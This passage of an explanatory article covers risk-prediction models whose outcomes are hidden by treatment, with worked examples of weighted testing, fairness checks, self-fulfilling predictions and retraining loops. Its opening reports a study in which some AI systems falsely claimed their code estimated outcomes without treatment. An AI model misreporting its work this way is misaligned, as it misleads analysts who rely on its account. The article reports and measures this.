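Some of these responses are still useful, because an analyst who reads a warning can ask for a different model. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that acknowledged the problem without fixing it, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate the outcome without an investigation. False claims to have solved the problem are more dangerous. With the plain descriptions, 8.1% of the earlier systems' responses contained a misleading claim, nearly always that the code estimated the outcome without treatment when it did not. Among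 the newer systems, only 2 of 1,350 responses did.

The researchers did not run any of the code. Another AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the responses. In the main sample used to check its grading of newer systems, it agreed with a human author on 104 of 105 responses about whether the code suited the target.

### The same methods, accepted and criticised

Zhang and Coston count code as suitable if it trains only on untreated cases, includes treatment as a predictor and then sets it to "no", or weights the untreated cases to represent everyone. Van Geloven and colleagues warn against the first two.

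The two papers do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the data. Zhang and Coston assume no unmeasured confounding and enough overlap, and the derivation above shows that the methods work under those conditions. Van Geloven and colleagues describe ordinary medical records, where doctors often act on information missing from the data. A high score in the test therefore means that a system aimed at the right quantity, but not that its code would estimate that quantity correctly from a real agency's records.

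An analyst needs to know which assumptions the code relies on, but the systems often left them out. When the request told them to train on untreated cases, only 2.4% of the earlier systems' suitable responses and 21% of the newer systems' named at least one assumption. The study's detailed results imply that when the newer systems had to work out the method from the shortest plain description, they named an assumption in about 72% of the responses that could be graded on this point. The systems may have explained less under the direct instruction because it already specified the method.

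The job-training data show why the assumptions matter. About nine in ten of the untreated people came from a separate survey rather than the training experiment. The researchers had also removed a column of earlier earnings to make the data harder to recognise, and those earnings may help explain both who entered training and what people earned later. A model trained on the untreated people could therefore give a poor estimate of what the trainees would have earned without the programme. Yet the newer systems wrote suitable code without a hint most often in this setting, and only 7 of those 117 responses named an assumption.

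## Testing a model against outcomes that treatment has hidden

Developers usually test a risk model on records they set aside before training. This held-out test can detect when a model has fitted quirks of its training cases, because those quirks will not recur in new ones. Masking goes undetected, however, because doctors treated the training and test patients under the same past practice.

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients, doctors treated 90% of group A and 20% of group B. An ordinary model learned a risk of death of 7.5% for A and 11.2% for B, although the risks without treatment were 30% and 12%. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 1,000 new patients from each group and treats them as before. About 75 die in A and 112 in B, so the model is well calibrated.

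To find the AUC, the developer pairs each of the 187 patients who died with each of the 1,813 who lived, which makes 339,031 pairs. In 103,600 of them, the patient who died was in B and the survivor was in A, so the model gave the higher score to the right person. In another 168,831, both patients came from the same group and had the same score, and each of these ties counts as half:

AUC = (103,600 + ½ × 168,831) / 339,031 = 0.55

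That is a weak result, as expected from a model with only two scores, but it is better than guessing. A model that gave the correct risks without treatment would do worse on the same test. It would predict 420 deaths instead of 187, and its AUC would be 0.45, so a developer choosing between the two would pick the ordinary model.

### Weighting the untreated patients

A model meant to predict risk without treatment should be tested against the deaths that would have occurred if doctors had treated nobody. The developer can estimate those deaths from the untreated patients in the test data if there is no unmeasured confounding and every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated (overlap).

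The developer first sets aside the treated patients, which leaves 100 untreated people in A, or 10% of the group, and 800 in B, or 80%. The developer then weights each remaining patient by one divided by their group's untreated share, so a patient in A counts as 10 people and a patient in B as 1.25.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients | 100 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 30 | 96 |
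| Weight per patient | 10 | 1.25 |
| Weighted patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weighted deaths | 300 | 120 |
| Risk without treatment | 30% | 12% |
| Ordinary model's prediction | 7.5% | 11.2% |

The ordinary model now looks badly calibrated, with 187 predicted deaths against 420. The developer calculates the AUC as before, but with the weighted numbers. There are 420 × 1,580 = 663,600 pairs. The model ranks 84,000 of them correctly and ties on 315,600, so

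AUC = (84,000 + ½ × 315,600) / 663,600 = 0.36

which is clearly worse than guessing. The model with the correct risks scores 0.64.

If the treated patients are set aside, the remaining patients need to be weighted. Without weighting, group B would make up 89% of the test set, the overall death rate would be 14% instead of 21%, and the ordinary model's AUC would be 0.43.

With several features, the developer fits a model of the chance of treatment, p(x), and gives each person the weight

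w = (1 − T) / (1 − p(x))

Treated people get a weight of zero. Among people with the same features, the average weight is 1, so weighting restores each kind of patient to its original share of the population. Zhang and Coston use this to show that the weighted average of recorded outcomes equals the risk without treatment. The same weights can be used with other measures of accuracy, such as squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. In the example, the ordinary model has a lower squared error than the other model on the held-out test (0.084 versus 0.110) but a higher one on the weighted test (0.183 versus 0.158).

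Keogh and van Geloven point out that, besides the model's predictors, the test data must include any other variables needed to correct for confounding and must show when people started and stopped treatment. The developer should re-estimate the weights in the test data, because doctors there may select patients for treatment differently from doctors in the training data.

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a second model that predicts outcomes without treatment, and it gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the second model is correct.

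### Studies that compared the tests

A simulation can show which test is right, because the researchers know what would have happened to everyone without treatment. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) simulated 1,000 people at a time, about half of whom received a treatment that lowered a numerical outcome by 3 points. They fitted an ordinary model to everyone in the training half and a weighted model to the untreated people only.

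Over 10,000 simulations, the ordinary model had an average squared error of 2.9 on recorded outcomes, compared with 5.5 for the second model. Measured against the outcomes that would have occurred without treatment, the errors were 3.6 and 1.0, so the ordinary test had ranked the models in the wrong order. The weighted test also gave 3.6 and 1.0, using only recorded data. It was still correct when Boyer and colleagues fitted both models as straight lines to data that followed a curve. A developer can therefore use the weighted test on any score, including a poorly built one from someone else.

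With real data, the tests can disagree, and the true answer is unknown. Coston and colleagues tested their two child-welfare models in three ways. On recorded outcomes, the ordinary model did better, and the model of risk without an investigation seemed to predict too many new calls. On uninvestigated calls alone, the two did about equally well. In a doubly robust test that covered all the calls, the model of risk without an investigation was well calibrated and ranked cases better, while the ordinary model underestimated risk.

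Coston and colleagues had reason to trust the third result, because in their artificial data the doubly robust test came closest to the truth, while the wrong model again scored best on recorded outcomes. The third test still depends on the hotline's records capturing what call workers knew, so the comparison with social workers' later decisions is useful as separate evidence. In that comparison, the ordinary model did slightly worse than guessing.

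The difference was much smaller in a study of heart disease. Boyer and colleagues used records from a long-running American study to predict ten-year risk without statins. Of the 4,149 participants who met their criteria, 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. They fitted an ordinary model and one weighted to represent people who stayed off statins.

| Test | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, weighted model |
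|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Second outcome model only | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Weights only | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Doubly robust | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The weighted model does better on all three tests of risk without statins, but the margins are about the size of the standard errors, which run from 0.015 to 0.029. (The paper's text reports lower AUCs for these tests than for the ordinary test, but its table shows higher ones.) The three tests should agree if the models they rely on are right, so Boyer and colleagues take the gaps between the results as a sign that at least one of those models is wrong.

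When treatment can start at any time, the test has to follow people over the whole period. Keogh and van Geloven stop counting a person's follow-up once their treatment departs from the plan that the prediction assumes. They then weight each remaining person by 1 divided by that person's chance of having kept to the plan so far. They applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. Their models' average predicted risk of dying, or becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one.

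The models predicted fairly well who would deteriorate without a transplant (AUC 0.78), but hardly at all who would do badly after one (AUC 0.55). A surgeon deciding who should get the next liver needs both predictions, and a single test on recorded outcomes would have combined their accuracy into one score.

Keogh and van Geloven also ran a simpler test, which compared predictions with outcomes only among people who had followed each plan, without weights. The AUCs barely changed, at 0.78 and 0.58. The largest difference was for the model without transplant, which reduced squared error by 66.8% in the weighted test and 18.2% in the simpler one, compared with giving everyone the average risk. There is reason to doubt the higher figure, because a well-calibrated model that removed two-thirds of the squared error would need an AUC of at least 0.83. The study's simulations are better evidence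 against the simpler test. In them, the test made a correct model of risk without treatment look badly calibrated and overestimated how well the model ranked people.

### Comparing error rates between groups

Analysts often check whether a score is fair by comparing its errors between groups, such as men and women. One common measure is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who were flagged as high-risk. If past practice treated the groups differently, recorded outcomes can make a fair score look unfair.

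Coston and colleagues imagine a school that uses a model to decide which students need tutoring before an exam. The tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without tutoring. The model flags exactly those 80 students. Twenty of the flagged boys go to tutoring and pass.

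In the records, the model had flagged 20 of the 80 boys who passed, a false positive rate of 25%, and none of the 60 girls who passed. The model seems biased against boys, although it made no mistakes about who needed help. If the school raised the threshold for boys in response, some boys who need a tutor would no longer get one.

Similarly, in the hotline data, the model of risk without an investigation seemed to be calibrated differently for Black and white children when it was measured against recorded outcomes. Call workers had investigated reports about Black children more often, and investigations appear to have reduced the number of new calls. In the doubly robust test, the model was well calibrated for both groups.

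Correcting a fair score with the wrong test can make it unfair. In their artificial data, Coston and colleagues started with a score that averaged 50% in both groups among people who would come to harm without treatment. They then applied a standard method that adjusts scores until the groups have equal error rates on recorded outcomes. The average for these people fell to 42% in the group that past practice had treated more often and to 36% in the other. The adjustment made it harder for people in the second group to get help, though they had already received less of it.

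Coston and colleagues prove that equal error rates across groups on recorded outcomes imply equal rates on the outcomes that would have occurred without treatment only if a strict balance condition holds. The condition is met if, for example, treatment and its results are unrelated to group membership. That is unlikely in child welfare or criminal justice, where research suggests that agencies intervene more often with some racial groups even at the same level of risk.

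Some researchers define fairness with a different hypothetical, asking what a person's risk would be if they belonged to another race. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) rejects this definition for child-welfare screening because call workers have to respond to the danger a child is actually in.

### Where the weighted test fails

The weighted test cannot help if doctors admitted every asthma patient, because the weight would be one divided by zero. Software may still produce an answer, since a smooth formula for the chance of admission can give asthma patients a small but positive estimated chance of home care, but any result for them then comes from data on people without asthma.

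Even when overlap holds, a group may have too few untreated patients to give a useful estimate. In the two-group example, the 30% estimate for A comes from 100 untreated patients and has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If doctors had left only 10 of the 1,000 untreated, each would count as 100 people, and the margin would be about 28 points.

Pajouheshnia and colleagues also tried the weighted test in their simulations. In the three versions below, half the patients received a drug that halved their odds of the outcome. The table shows the AUC from each test and, in brackets, the number of outcomes divided by the number predicted, which should be 1.

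| How doctors chose whom to treat | Truth | Ignoring treatment | Untreated only | Untreated, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More often at higher risk | 0.67 (1.00) | 0.63 (0.76) | 0.65 (1.01) | 0.66 (1.00) |
| Nearly everyone above 18% risk | 0.67 (1.00) | 0.59 (0.72) | 0.60 (1.01) | 0.57 (0.98) |
| Partly by a strong unrecorded sign | 0.62 (1.00) | 0.61 (0.76) | 0.57 (0.39) | 0.57 (0.38) |

The weighted test worked well in the first row, where both assumptions hold. In the second row, so few high-risk people went untreated that the result depended on chance. The weighted AUC had a standard deviation of 0.15 across simulated datasets, compared with 0.02 if nobody had been treated.

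In the third row, the weighted test is further from the truth than the test that ignores treatment. Doctors had treated people with the unrecorded sign, so the untreated people were at much lower risk than one would estimate from their records. The weighting used them to represent the treated patients, so the model appeared to predict more than twice as many outcomes as it should. A developer who trusted this test might have lowered the model's predictions even though they were correct.

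Milder violations of the assumptions cause less error. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately broke the assumptions in one set of simulations, the weighted test was still closer to the truth than the unweighted one in 58 of 64 comparisons.

Sperrin and colleagues tried a weighted check on British heart-risk records, but it failed because a few weights were enormous. They relied mainly on another method, which used published treatment effects to estimate when each person would have developed heart disease under a different treatment, then compared the predictions with those adjusted outcomes. Assuming larger or smaller treatment effects barely changed the results for the whole group. This is only mildly reassuring, because about 7% of the people were taking blood pressure drugs at the start, so an error in the drugs' effect could not have changed the overall figures much.

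### What bounds can add

When doctors may have acted on unrecorded signs, an analyst can report a range for the risk without treatment instead of a single figure. Without assumptions, this range is usually too wide to help. In group A, 30 untreated patients died. The 900 treated patients might all have lived or all have died without treatment, so the risk is between 3% and 93%. For group B, it is between 9.6% and 29.6%.

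Assuming a limit on how much the treated patients differed from the untreated ones narrows the possible risks considerably. Suppose that without treatment, the treated patients would have died at between 1 and 1.5 times the rate of untreated patients in the same group. A's risk without treatment is then between 30% and 43.5%, and B's is between 12% and 13.2%. Even A's lowest possible risk is higher than B's highest, so the hospital can reject the ordinary model's ranking without knowing the exact risks.

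The analyst can also calculate what would overturn the conclusion. B's risk is 12%, and A's would be that low only if its treated patients would have died at a 10% rate without treatment, a third of the rate among its untreated patients. The doctors may be able to judge whether the patients they sent home were three times as likely to die without treatment as those they admitted.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applies this idea to 372,346 loan applications at a large Australian bank. About a third led to a loan, so nobody knows whether the other applicants would have repaid. If applicants without a loan would have defaulted as often as borrowers with the same features, the bank's risk score had an AUC of 0.637. If they might have defaulted up to 1.5 times as often, the AUC could be from 0.575 to 0.705.

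The score's squared error was 24% larger for borrowers with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. Rambachan and colleagues found that this gap could disappear across all applications only if applicants without a loan would have been at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

Bounds depend on a limit that the analyst must choose on other grounds, and choosing 1.1 will give a narrow range that looks precise. Bounds also require overlap, because if every asthma patient entered hospital, there is no death rate at home to multiply by 1.5.

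### Trials that randomise access to a model

A trial can avoid the problem of hidden outcomes by randomly assigning some doctors or wards to see a model's scores and others to work without them, as the Pittsburgh pneumonia group proposed in 1997. Researchers then compare the outcomes of the two groups of patients. Because access to the scores was random, they need no weights and no assumptions about how doctors chose whom to treat.

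Such a trial measures the effect of using the model, which depends on both the model's accuracy and what doctors do with it. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example runs one, with equal numbers of patients from A and B in each arm. Doctors who follow the score treat the group it rates as riskier and send the other group home.

| What doctors do | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Work without a score | 94 |
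| Always follow the ordinary score | 190 |
| Follow the ordinary score for half their patients | 142 |
| Always follow a correct score of risk without treatment | 85 |
| See the correct score but ignore it | 94 |

The second and third rows describe the same model with the same accuracy, but one has twice as many extra deaths as the other. The last row shows that even a perfect score saves nobody if it doesn't change what doctors do. No test on old records can measure a model's effect on deaths, because that depends on how doctors will respond.

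The trial by Marrie and colleagues tested the whole treatment pathway that doctors received, including the pneumonia score. To isolate the score's effect, it would have needed a third set of hospitals with the pathway but no score. The result is also an average, so it can miss harm to a small group such as asthma patients.

The usual objection to trials is that they are slow and expensive. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, describe this problem for new radiotherapy machines. Trial results may arrive after hospitals have had to decide, and manufacturers have little reason to pay for a trial whose benefits their competitors would share. The developer of a risk model may also release a new version before a trial of the old one has finished.

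Trials take longer when the effect to be detected is smaller, because they need more patients. In the example, always following the ordinary score doubles the death rate, and a trial with about 200 patients on each side would have an 80% chance of detecting that. The correct score lowers the death rate only from 9.4% to 8.5%, and detecting that improvement would take nearly 18,000 patients on each side. A hospital that cannot run the larger trial could still run the smaller one to rule out serious harm.

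A trial of a score can also be cheaper than a trial of a drug, because the hospital's software can control who sees the score and the hospital already records deaths. If managers plan to introduce the model one ward at a time, they can randomize the order and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. Assigning whole wards requires more patients than assigning individuals, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. But if doctors saw scores for only some of their patients, what they learned could affect how they treated the rest.

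Meijerink and colleagues describe a way to judge a new treatment when a trial is impossible. Researchers build a model from patients who all received the old treatment, use it to predict how patients on the new treatment would have done on the old one, and compare the predictions with what happened. Their example uses artificial data on proton therapy, a more precise form of radiotherapy, for head and neck cancer. A model built from 750 patients who had conventional radiotherapy predicted that 47% of 93 proton patients would have had trouble swallowing six months later if they had received conventional radiotherapy instead. After proton therapy, 25% did, which suggests that it lowered the risk by 22 percentage points.

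A hospital could judge a new risk score in a similar way, by comparing the number of deaths after it adopts the score with the number that a model of past practice predicts. An ordinary model's dependence on past practice helps here, because the hospital wants to know how many patients would have died if care had not changed.

The method works only if nothing else that affects the outcome has changed. Meijerink and colleagues warn that planning for conventional radiotherapy may have improved over the years, so a model built from earlier patients would predict too many complications and exaggerate the benefit of protons. Similarly, a hospital that introduced a risk score and a better antibiotic in the same month might credit the score with lives that the antibiotic saved. In a randomised trial, both groups would get the antibiotic, so it would not distort the comparison.

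## When using the model changes the outcomes

Once a hospital adopts a risk score, the score influences who gets treatment, and treatment affects who dies. Those deaths then enter the records that developers use to check the score or train its next version. A trial before adoption can show whether the first version helps patients, but not what will happen when developers retrain it on data that its use has affected.

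How accurate the score looks after adoption depends on what staff do when it predicts a bad outcome. If they treat the patient and the treatment works, the predicted event doesn't happen. This self-defeating prediction can make a useful score look inaccurate. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If staff withhold treatment because the case seems hopeless, the patient does badly, as predicted, and a harmful score can look accurate.

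### A useful score that looks inaccurate

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and the drop often doesn't happen.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk and another 1,000 a 10% risk, and both figures are correct for patients who receive no extra treatment. Its AUC is then 0.66. Doctors start treating everyone in the first group, which cuts that group's risk to 5% and prevents 250 of the 300 expected events. The first group now has 50 events and the second has 100, so the AUC falls to 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

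Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) made this point in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. The better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will seem to lose accuracy. They warn that refitting the model to new records is not always the best response. In the example, the refitted model would give the first group a 5% risk, which is correct only while doctors keep treating that group.

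Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If nearly every patient with a high score received fluids and few had a drop in blood pressure, the loss of accuracy may be a sign of success, but the same figures would appear if the new patients had been less ill to begin with.

### Life support after a brain haemorrhage

Self-fulfilling predictions are hardest to detect when doctors withdraw life support, because death nearly always follows. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a hypothetical patient, Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery at best, and they and his family decide to let him die. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

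Much of the evidence comes from patients with bleeding in the brain. *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (Becker et al., 2001) studied 87 of them. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors had withdrawn support. Once withdrawal was added to a model that predicted outcomes, none of the other variables improved the predictions. Because withdrawal leads to death, it would dominate such a model even if doctors had withdrawn support only from patients who could not have survived, so this result does not prove that the doctors were wrong. But in a survey, doctors did tend to be too pessimistic about such patients.

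Doctors often measure the severity of an intracerebral haemorrhage with the ICH score, which runs from 0 to 6 and depends on age, level of consciousness, and the size and location of the bleeding. *Severity assessment in maximally treated ICH patients* (Sembill, Gerner and colleagues, 2017) tested the score on 583 patients in Germany. Doctors limited treatment within the first 24 hours for 112 of them, all of whom died. The score predicted whose treatment doctors would limit (AUC 0.88) better than it predicted who would die (0.80).

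Among the 471 fully treated patients, the score's AUC for death was only 0.67. Some drop is expected because leaving out the sickest patients makes the rest more alike and harder to rank. The death rates are stronger evidence. The score predicted that 97% of fully treated patients with a score of 4 or more would die, but 42% did.

These patients may still have been less ill than others with the same score. The ICH score does not count brainstem reflexes, and some reflexes were missing in 67% of the patients with limited treatment but in only 8.5% of the fully treated. Sembill and colleagues therefore matched 69 of the 112 patients with limited treatment to similar patients who had received full treatment. Of those 69 fully treated patients, 35 survived, and 13 recovered well enough to walk without another person's help. The 43 patients left out of the matching were probably among the worst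 cases, so the same survival rate may not apply to them.

In *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015), five US hospitals followed 109 patients whom they planned to treat fully for at least five days. The ICH score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but only 20% did. Improvements in care since the score was developed may explain some of the gap. The study also left out 148 potential participants because doctors or families had decided early against resuscitation, and these patients were older and less conscious on arrival.

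Whether withdrawing treatment makes a prediction self-fulfilling also depends on which outcome is predicted. Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera (2016), in *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage*, built models from fully treated patients and applied them to 26 patients who had died after withdrawal. With continued treatment, many of the 26 might have survived, but few would have recovered well. Their median predicted risk of dying in hospital was 35%, and their median predicted risk of being dead or severely disabled a year later was 98%.

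That is a much bleaker estimate than the 13 good recoveries among Sembill's 69 matched patients, probably in part because Weimer and colleagues studied a hospital that withdrew support from only 7% of its patients, while the German doctors limited treatment for 19% on the first day. A hospital that withdraws support from fewer patients probably chooses those with less chance of recovery. Research on cardiac arrest also provides some evidence in favor of careful withdrawal. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on life support despite poor signs. The hospital in that study usually waited at least seven days before deciding.

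Withdrawal of life support remains common. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (Massad, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,426 patients in Florida. Doctors withdrew it from 13% of those with scores of 0 to 2, 58% of those with 3 or 4, and 73% of those with 5 or 6. The study can't show that the score caused these decisions, because doctors would consider age and consciousness, which are part of the score, even without it. Region, insurance and race also helped predict withdrawal. If hospitals in one region stop treatment sooner for similar patients, a model trained on the resulting deaths will predict a higher risk for patients there, and doctors who trust it may stop treatment even sooner.

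### How a harmful model can keep a good AUC

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when using a model can harm patients even though its AUC holds steady or rises. In their example, a medical centre has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help.

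Here are some invented numbers, with 100 patients of each kind:

| Patients alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. Managers who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved. A similar risk exists in lung cancer care, where doctors use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

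The proof covers a deliberately simple setting:

- treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no, and so is the one feature the model uses;
- past practice treated everyone or nobody;
- the new rule treats people whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, which separates the two groups;
- the mix of patients stays the same.

Only one group's treatment then changes. If that group's outcomes move further from the other group's, in the direction the model predicted, the AUC rises. Whether this is good or bad news depends on which group it is:

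| Whom the new rule treats | Past practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treated nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treated nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the sepsis example in the last.

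When doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC stays the same or rises, whether the rule gives some patients a useful treatment or takes it away from others. This is true however accurate the model was on the old data. When doctors treat high-risk patients instead, the rule can cause harm while the AUC rises only if the treatment makes those patients worse. This should be less common, since regulators usually approve a treatment only after trials show that it helps on average.

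Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations with moderate treatment effects. Some harmful rules raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment was beneficial on average.

The table can mislead when doctors treated some patients and not others, as is usually the case. In the earlier two-group example, doctors had treated most of group A but few of group B. When the hospital adopts the ordinary score and treats only B, deaths rise from 187 to 380 and the AUC falls from 0.55 to 0.32. Someone who assumed that doctors had previously treated nobody would wrongly conclude from the table's last row that adopting the score was beneficial.

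### Calibration before and after adoption

A calibration check would have detected the change in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. It would also have flagged the useful sepsis model, which predicted a 30% risk for patients whose risk turned out to be 5%. Poor calibration after adoption therefore shows that something changed, but not whether patients are better off.

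Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if an ordinary model is calibrated both before and after adoption, using it has not changed anything that affects outcomes. Let p(x) be the share of a group treated before adoption and q(x) the share treated afterwards. As defined earlier, r₀(x) is the risk without treatment and b(x) is the benefit of treatment.

1. The group's recorded risk is r₀(x) − p(x) · b(x) before adoption and r₀(x) − q(x) · b(x) afterwards.
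2. The model gives the two groups different scores, so everyone with the same score belongs to the same group. If the model is calibrated on the old data, each group's score equals its recorded risk before adoption.
3. If the model is also calibrated on the new data, the same score equals the group's recorded risk after adoption.
4. The two recorded risks are therefore equal, and subtracting one from the other gives (q(x) − p(x)) · b(x) = 0.
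5. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Either q(x) = p(x), so the share treated did not change, or b(x) = 0, so the treatment made no difference.

The proof assumes that nothing else changed the patients' risks. Suppose a score leads doctors to withhold a treatment, which raises a group's death rate by 3 percentage points, while better nursing lowers it by 3 points. The score stays calibrated, although the patients have lost a useful treatment.

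Step 2 can fail when a model uses many features, because different kinds of patients can then have the same score. Suppose 200 patients all score 20%, and a new rule treats them all for the first time. If treatment lowers the risk by 5 percentage points for half and raises it by 5 points for the rest, calibration at that score will be unchanged.

The result is a reason not to treat good calibration after adoption as evidence that an ordinary model improved treatment decisions. It is not a criticism of models that hospitals use only to forecast, for example to plan beds, and it does not apply to predictions of risk under a named treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that plans by US and European regulators to monitor medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance, and recommend paying more attention to changes in treatment and patient outcomes.

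### Retraining on the results of past predictions

When a score becomes inaccurate, developers often retrain it on recent data. In the two-group example, the risk of death is 30% without treatment and 5% with it in group A, and 12% and 8% in group B. Suppose the hospital treats every group that scores above 10%, and retrains the score each year on the previous year's 2,000 patients:

| Version | Score for A | Score for B | Group treated | Deaths that year |
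|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.5% | 11.2% | B | 380 |
| Second | 30% | 8% | A | 170 |
| Third | 5% | 12% | B | 380 |
| Fourth | 30% | 8% | A | 170 |

Each version of the model correctly describes the previous year, but deaths swing between 380 and 170. The AUC doesn't help distinguish good years from bad. It is 0.32 for the first version and 0.39 for the second when measured on each year's own outcomes, so both look worse than guessing, although the second saves 210 more lives.

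Keeping the older records in the training data only delays the problem. If the hospital gives every year equal weight, including the one before adoption, it always treats A and sometimes treats B under the second to fifth versions. Deaths stay between 130 and 170 a year. By the sixth version, the successful treatment of A has lowered A's average death rate in the training data, and the model scores A at 9.6% and B at 9.9%. The hospital therefore treats nobody, and 420 patients die.

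*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flu vaccination. A high risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, which lowers the recorded risk, and people using a later model could then conclude that vaccination is unnecessary.

They also show when repeated retraining will settle. If a higher score leads to more treatment, it also leads to a lower score in the next version. Suppose a group's risk is 30% without treatment and 5% with it, and the share that doctors treat is always twice the score. At a score of 30%, they treat 60% of the group, so the recorded risk is 15%, which becomes the next score. Later versions give 22.5%, 18.75% and 20.6%, and the score settles at 20%.

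If doctors react more strongly, the score may never settle. Suppose the share of patients they treat is five times the score, up to 100%. At a score of 30% they treat everyone, so the next score is 5%. At 5% they treat a quarter of the group, so the next score is 23.75%. That is high enough for them to treat everyone again, so the score keeps alternating between 5% and 23.75%.

Whether the score keeps swinging between two values depends on how strongly each score affects the next near the balance point, where a score would reproduce itself. Each point added to the score lowers the next one by half a point in the first case and by 1.25 points in the second. Liley and colleagues prove that the score will swing between two values if the drop is one point or more, unless the score starts exactly at the balance point. A strict cut-off such as 10% can produce swings because a tiny change in the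 score can switch treatment on or off for a whole group.

The proof assumes that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way, each round involves new patients, developers train only on the latest round, and each model predicts recorded risk perfectly. Real hospitals are less consistent, so regular swings are unlikely, but a retrained score will still reflect the treatment that the previous score led to.

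### Why a stable model may still be a bad one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) studies how using a model's predictions changes the outcomes being predicted. As Liley and colleagues explain, it distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one. A model is stable if retraining it on the data its use produces would leave it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower prediction error once in use. Both definitions concern prediction error, which can be low even when patients do badly.

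In a second example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, the heart-lung machine, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital stops offering ECMO to such patients, none of them survive, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance.

Further retraining does not change the model, so it is stable. Its prediction error for these patients is zero, so no other model could predict their outcomes better. If newer machines could now save half of these patients, the hospital could never learn this from its records.

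The retrained model is also calibrated before and after its own adoption. This agrees with the proof, because the second version changed nothing. The harm began with the first version, so comparing the two most recent versions would miss it. Liley and colleagues note that doctors are more likely to trust a score that doesn't keep changing, but they show that a stable score doesn't necessarily lead to the fewest bad outcomes.

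### Keeping some patients outside the loop

One remedy Liley and colleagues discuss is a hold-out group, a random set of patients whose doctors do not see the score. The software can either skip calculating these patients' scores or store them without showing them to anyone. Because the score cannot influence these patients' care, its use does not affect their outcomes.

Held-out patients' outcomes can still reflect other treatment. In the two-group example, doctors would treat these patients as they treated everyone before the score existed. Retraining on the hold-out group would stop the swings, but it would reproduce the first version's scores of 7.5% and 11.2%. The hospital would treat group B every year, and 380 of every 2,000 patients who were not held out would die. Liley and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nobody intervenes without a score.

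The hold-out group is more useful as a comparison. As in the earlier trial example, patients whose doctors followed the ordinary score would die about twice as often as the others, and a hospital could notice the difference within the first year.

Another remedy is to record who received treatment and why. If doctors treat strictly by the score, the records contain everything that determined treatment, so there is no unmeasured confounding. But a strict rule also removes overlap. Under the first version, every patient in B receives treatment and nobody in A does, so the new records can't show how either group would have done under the other decision.

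Doctors who override the score create some overlap. They probably override it because of something they see in the patient, so the record needs to include their reasons. The hospital should also keep its records from before it adopted the model, because they include untreated patients from both groups.

### Comparing patients near the threshold

A strict cut-off also lets researchers estimate the effect of treatment with a regression discontinuity design. If a hospital treats everyone who scores 10% or more, patients who score 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly alike, but only the second group gets treatment. The difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of treatment for people near the cut-off. This works only if doctors follow the cut-off closely and patients' risks do not jump at the same point for another reason.

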